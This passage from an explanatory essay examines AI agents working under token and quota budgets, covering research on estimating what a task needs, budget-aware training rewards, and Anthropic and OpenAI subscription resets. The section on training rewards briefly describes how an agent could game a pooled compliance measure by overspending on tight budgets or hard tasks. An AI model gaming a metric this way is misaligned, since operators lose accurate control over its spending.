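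In a more elaborate version, the agent checks its answer and keeps making new attempts until a budget runs out, and then a model picks the best answer. This agent used 87 of its 100 searches and got 24.6% right. A variant that stopped at the first answer to pass its own check got 18.7%, so the extra searches improved accuracy. The full version cost about $1.10 per question, compared with about 10 cents for the plain agent. Each additional correct answer therefore cost roughly $8, while each of the plain agent's correct answers cost 80 cents. Whether that counts as burning depends on how much a correct answer is worth to the person paying.

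### Predicting what a task will need

An agent with a limited allowance should have a rough estimate of how much a long job will use before starting it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make such estimates in *BAGEN*, using five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on a box-pushing puzzle, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each agent's work, replayed the recording up to each step, and prompted the same model to estimate how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or classify the task as impossible.

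A range scored zero if it did not include the true figure. Otherwise it scored 1 minus the ratio of its width to the true figure, with a minimum of zero. If the agent needed 1,000 more model tokens (the units of text by which AI companies measure use), a range of 900 to 1,100 scored 0.8, and a range of 400 to 1,600 scored zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, in the warehouse task, where half of its ranges contained the true figure. On all four tasks, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Performance on a task was only weakly related to accuracy in predicting how much of the budget it would use. In the search task, for example, Opus solved the most questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave accurate ranges more often.

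Under a renewing allowance, this optimism would lead an agent to start jobs it can't finish before the reset. Suppose an agent has 40,000 tokens left for the week and expects a job to take 30,000. If the job really takes 50,000, the agent will run out of tokens partway through and have nothing usable from the job until after the reset.

Lin and colleagues also calculated the effect of ending each run as soon as the model declared its task impossible. This would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Nearly all the saving came from the longer tasks.

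The value of those savings depends on when the allowance resets. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at 10,000 tokens each and half of them fail. If early stopping halves the tokens used on failures but also ends three tasks that would have succeeded, it saves 250,000 tokens, enough to attempt about 33 more tasks and complete about 16 of them. But if the allowance expires tonight and no other work is waiting, the saved tokens go unused and the agent has lost three successes. An agent with a weekly allowance should therefore be more willing to abandon a doubtful task early in the week than on the last evening.

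After Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the puzzle, its accuracy at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones rose from 26% to about 90%, but its estimated ranges still missed the true figure more than half the time. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when moved to another, so an agent that handles varied work probably can't learn this skill from one type of task.

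### Training an agent on many budgets

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* tests whether training can teach an agent to keep to whatever budget a user sets. The agents carry out requests in simulated apps by writing code, and they see their total and remaining budget at every step. Even with this information, the larger of two untrained models finished only 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget. Training that rewarded success within the budget raised this share, partly because agents learned to combine actions. With a 10-step budget, these agents made about 1.9 app requests per step, compared with about one for an agent trained on success alone.

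The designer has to decide whether to measure an agent's compliance across all users or separately for each budget. Suppose an agent may exceed its budget on 10% of tasks across all users, and half of the users set tight budgets. The agent can stay within that limit while overspending on 20% of the tasks with tight budgets and none of those with generous ones. The researchers call the overall measure pooled compliance, and two of their methods avoid it by measuring each budget separately and raising the penalty for any budget the agent exceeds too often.

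Even then, the agent can still do some pooling by trading easy tasks against hard ones. If one task in ten is hard, it could exceed the budget on every hard task and stay within the 10% limit.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose an agent near its limit can make one last attempt, which succeeds within the budget with probability p and otherwise goes over. A success within the budget scores 1, and giving up scores 0. If going over also scores 0, the attempt is always worth making. If going over scores −1, the attempt is worth

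p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so the agent should give up whenever p is below one half. In the experiments, the harsh penalty generally produced the best compliance. But its success rate within the budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 for the mild penalty. The researchers suspect that the harsh penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. An agent like this hoards its last few steps, although it has no later use for them.

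Neither penalty gives the agent a reason to leave part of its budget unused. Another reward does, by deducting points for use from the first step, up to half a point if the agent uses its whole budget. It averaged 3.75 points below the best method, barely worse than the mild penalty. Such a deduction would discourage an agent from using up its budget needlessly, and here it seems to have lowered performance only slightly. But most of the comparisons rest on a single training run, so differences this small may not be reliable.

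No method produced perfect compliance, so an operator with a strict budget still needs software that stops the agent. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. Ye and Tan propose contracts that end permanently once the agent has used up its resources. A weekly limit would have protected the team less than such a contract, because each reset would have given the stuck agents a new allowance. Eleven days can include parts of three calendar weeks, so the agents could have used three allowances.

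### When planning ahead pays

Planning ahead is useful only if a unit saved now has a better use later. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must act when something changes, for example by releasing an order once a supplier's website shows that it has passed inspection. The agent can detect the change only by checking, and it has a fixed number of checks for each simulated week.

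Di and colleagues compared two schedules with the same number of checks over the same recorded weeks. One always used the checks that were most useful at that moment, and the other was planned using the whole week. They scored performance from 0 to 1, counting both missed and mistaken actions. Planning over the whole week raised the score by 0.007 with 10 checks a week and by 0.004 with 21. It added nothing with 31 or 42, because the allowance covered every useful check, as it does in the four-day example when the agent has as many units as days left.

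To confirm that scarcity was the cause, the researchers kept the limit at 21 checks and added 21 more events a week for the agent to catch. The advantage of foresight rose from zero to 0.0065. At both lower limits, 10 and 21 checks, a simple policy that ignored the future ran out of checks in all 30 test weeks. It then missed an average of about 18 useful opportunities a week with 10 checks and about 9 with 21.

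These gains are small even when checks are scarce. Foresight looks more valuable when compared with the simple timing rules that a programmer might write. The best of these rules checked more often as deadlines approached. When the limit was 10 checks, it needed 50% more checks to match a policy trained on the far-sighted schedules. When the limit was 21, it needed about 20% more.

This is evidence about when planning is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that language models can plan, because a small statistical model decided when to check while the language model handled the instructions. The scores also didn't deduct anything for a check, so a pointless one on the last day wouldn't have lowered them.

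### Limits on AI subscriptions

Most people who pay for AI have to plan around quota resets. In *Beyond rate limits*, Cohen (2026), an OpenAI engineer, writes that a hard stop frustrates people who are getting value from the product. But a weekly limit helps the company, and not only by spreading load. In *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, Max Woolf (2026), a data scientist who uses these tools heavily, points out that without a weekly limit, a subscriber could use a month's allowance in a day and then cancel.

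Anthropic's five-hour and weekly limits vary a little between plans. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, the Max and Ultra plans have a second weekly limit for the Fable model, and verified Ultra accounts have no five-hour limit. Anthropic advises subscribers with a five-hour limit to plan intensive work around their five-hour windows.

OpenAI's Go plan has a monthly allowance for Codex, the company's coding agent. The Plus plan has a five-hour and a weekly allowance, and the Pro plan has a weekly one. From December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have one allowance for both ChatGPT and Codex, measured in model tokens. Subscribers can more easily find a good use for leftover allowance because they can use it on either product, but a long research task in ChatGPT can leave too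 little for coding.

Subscribers who reach a limit at either company can buy credits to continue, which reduces the incentive to save allowance. If a task is worth more than the credits it would take, a subscriber can use allowance on it now and buy credits if a better task comes along. The option to buy credits doesn't reduce the incentive to use up the plan's allowance before it resets, because unused allowance still expires.

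Anthropic is also adding an expiry date to credits bought from 7 December 2026, which will generally lapse after 12 months. Credits bought earlier don't expire. Subscribers can mostly avoid wasting credits by buying small amounts, but they can't choose the size of a weekly allowance.

### Free resets that leave people worse off

Between 9 and 17 July 2026, OpenAI reset the weekly Codex allowance six times without warning, including twice on 10 July. Woolf, a subscriber paying $100 a month (about $25 a week), usually still had at least half of the weekly allowance left when a reset came, so each one felt like a waste of $12. Woolf had already set phone reminders for the exact times of scheduled resets, and now felt pressure to invent projects to use up the allowance before the next unannounced one.

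A free reset can do harm because, like a purchased one, it replaces the old reset date. OpenAI gives the example of a weekly period that is due to end on Friday but restarts on Tuesday. The subscriber gets a full allowance three days early but loses whatever was left of the old one. All later scheduled resets also come three days earlier, which in the long run is worth three-sevenths of a weekly allowance. For someone who would otherwise use everything, the gain, measured in weekly allowances, is therefore

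share of the week remaining − share of the allowance remaining.

A subscriber with 10% left on that Tuesday gains a third of a weekly allowance. One who has used it evenly has 43% left and gains nothing, while one who has saved 80% for a big job on Thursday loses 37%. The surprise reset rewards people who use their allowance early and penalises those who plan. Woolf also found that the new week didn't begin until the first prompt after the reset, so a subscriber who is too busy to send one loses a further seventh of a weekly allowance for each day of delay.

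By this measure Woolf probably came out ahead, even though the $12 was a loss compared with what Woolf could have used. Each of the first five resets gave a new allowance, which the next reset cut short. Those five allowances covered eight days, in which the normal schedule Woolf had paid for would have supplied 1.14 allowances, so Woolf needed to use only 23% of each to match it.

The urge to invent work still makes sense, because allowance left today is worth little when a free reset is likely tomorrow. In the four-day example with random resets, doubling the chance of a reset from 25% to 50% a night lowers the agent's standard from 0.45 to 0.27. Woolf also tried to predict the resets. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Woolf considered using up the allowance on the older model in the hope of a reset at the launch. Woolf decided against it, but the reset did happen.

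Raising the allowance without moving the reset date avoids the problem. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised the coding agent's weekly limits by 50% from 13 May to 19 July and left the five-hour limits unchanged. Nobody lost savings or had to change plans, but some subscribers may have been unable to use the extra allowance because it took more five-hour sessions to use up. If eight full sessions had used up the old weekly limit, for example, the new one would have taken twelve.

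Woolf is one unusually attentive user, so this example doesn't show that most subscribers set alarms for their resets. Users on OpenAI's forum have made similar complaints. In *Urgent account investigation*, a user reports three automatic resets that came after only light use and disrupted planned development work.

### Resets to save for later

OpenAI now also offers banked resets, which subscribers can save and use when they choose. *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex*, a forum post about their launch in June 2026, explains that OpenAI introduced banked resets after complaints from people who had carefully matched their usage to their needs. OpenAI still gave automatic resets after the launch, including in July.

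A banked reset is worth most to someone who runs out early in the week. A subscriber with nothing left and five days to go gains about 70% of a weekly allowance by using one. OpenAI prevents some mistakes by blocking a reset when every allowance it covers is at least 80% full. But a subscriber can still use one with 70% left on the day before the scheduled reset, giving up that 70% to bring the next reset forward by one day.

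Banked resets are a form of carryover with a time limit. Those that OpenAI gives people for referring friends normally expire 30 days after they arrive. Banking a reset weakens the weekly deadline, but the expiry date adds another. A subscriber who still has plenty of allowance when that date comes must use the reset for little benefit or lose it.

Banked resets also make large bursts possible. A subscriber can use up an allowance, restore it, and use it up again, although applying two resets at once doesn't produce a 200% allowance. Someone with three banked resets, on a plan with only a weekly limit, could use four weekly allowances in quick succession. OpenAI controls this risk by deciding how many resets to give out.

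A subscriber can give Codex some control over its own limit by allowing it to use a banked reset when asked, once the five-hour or weekly allowance is down to 10%. On a plan with both, the five-hour allowance could be nearly gone while 60% of the weekly one remained. If the reset restarted the week two days early, the subscriber would lose 31% of a weekly allowance to avoid a wait of at most five hours. An agent that considered only its current task might well recommend this.

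### What a test of reset rules would need

None of these experiments compares reset rules. Even in Di and colleagues' simulated weeks, nothing an agent does in one week affects the next.

A better test would run the same agent through many periods in a row, with tasks of different value and the same average allowance under each rule. Waiting for burning to happen would be slow. In the four-day example, it happens in about 9% of periods when unused units expire and under 3% when one unit can carry over, so an experimenter would need roughly 240 periods under each rule to detect the difference reliably.

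Offering the agent particular opportunities on particular days would be quicker. Two opportunities are enough to tell three rules apart, if the agent has one unit when each is offered.

| Rule | Response of a patient agent to an opportunity worth 0.6 on day 1 | Response to one worth 0.3 on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Units expire | Refuse | Accept |
| One unit can carry over | Refuse | Refuse |
| Rolling window | Accept | Refuse |

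The agent would need to know the date, its balance and the reset rule. It would also need a record of earlier periods from the operator, because a language model doesn't otherwise remember them. Unlike those of Liu and colleagues, the instructions should not encourage the agent to use what is left. Otherwise, an agent that used its last unit might only be following advice.

Unlike the learning programs in the previous section, language models are trained on many accounts of officials who rush to spend their budgets in September, and they might imitate those officials even where saving would earn more. The experimenter could check for this by describing the same rule in unfamiliar terms, for example as seeds that spoil instead of a budget that expires. A model might also hurry or stop early merely because it is told that little of its allowance remains. To measure this, the experimenter could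 show some agents a falsely low balance and see whether their work gets worse while they still have plenty left.
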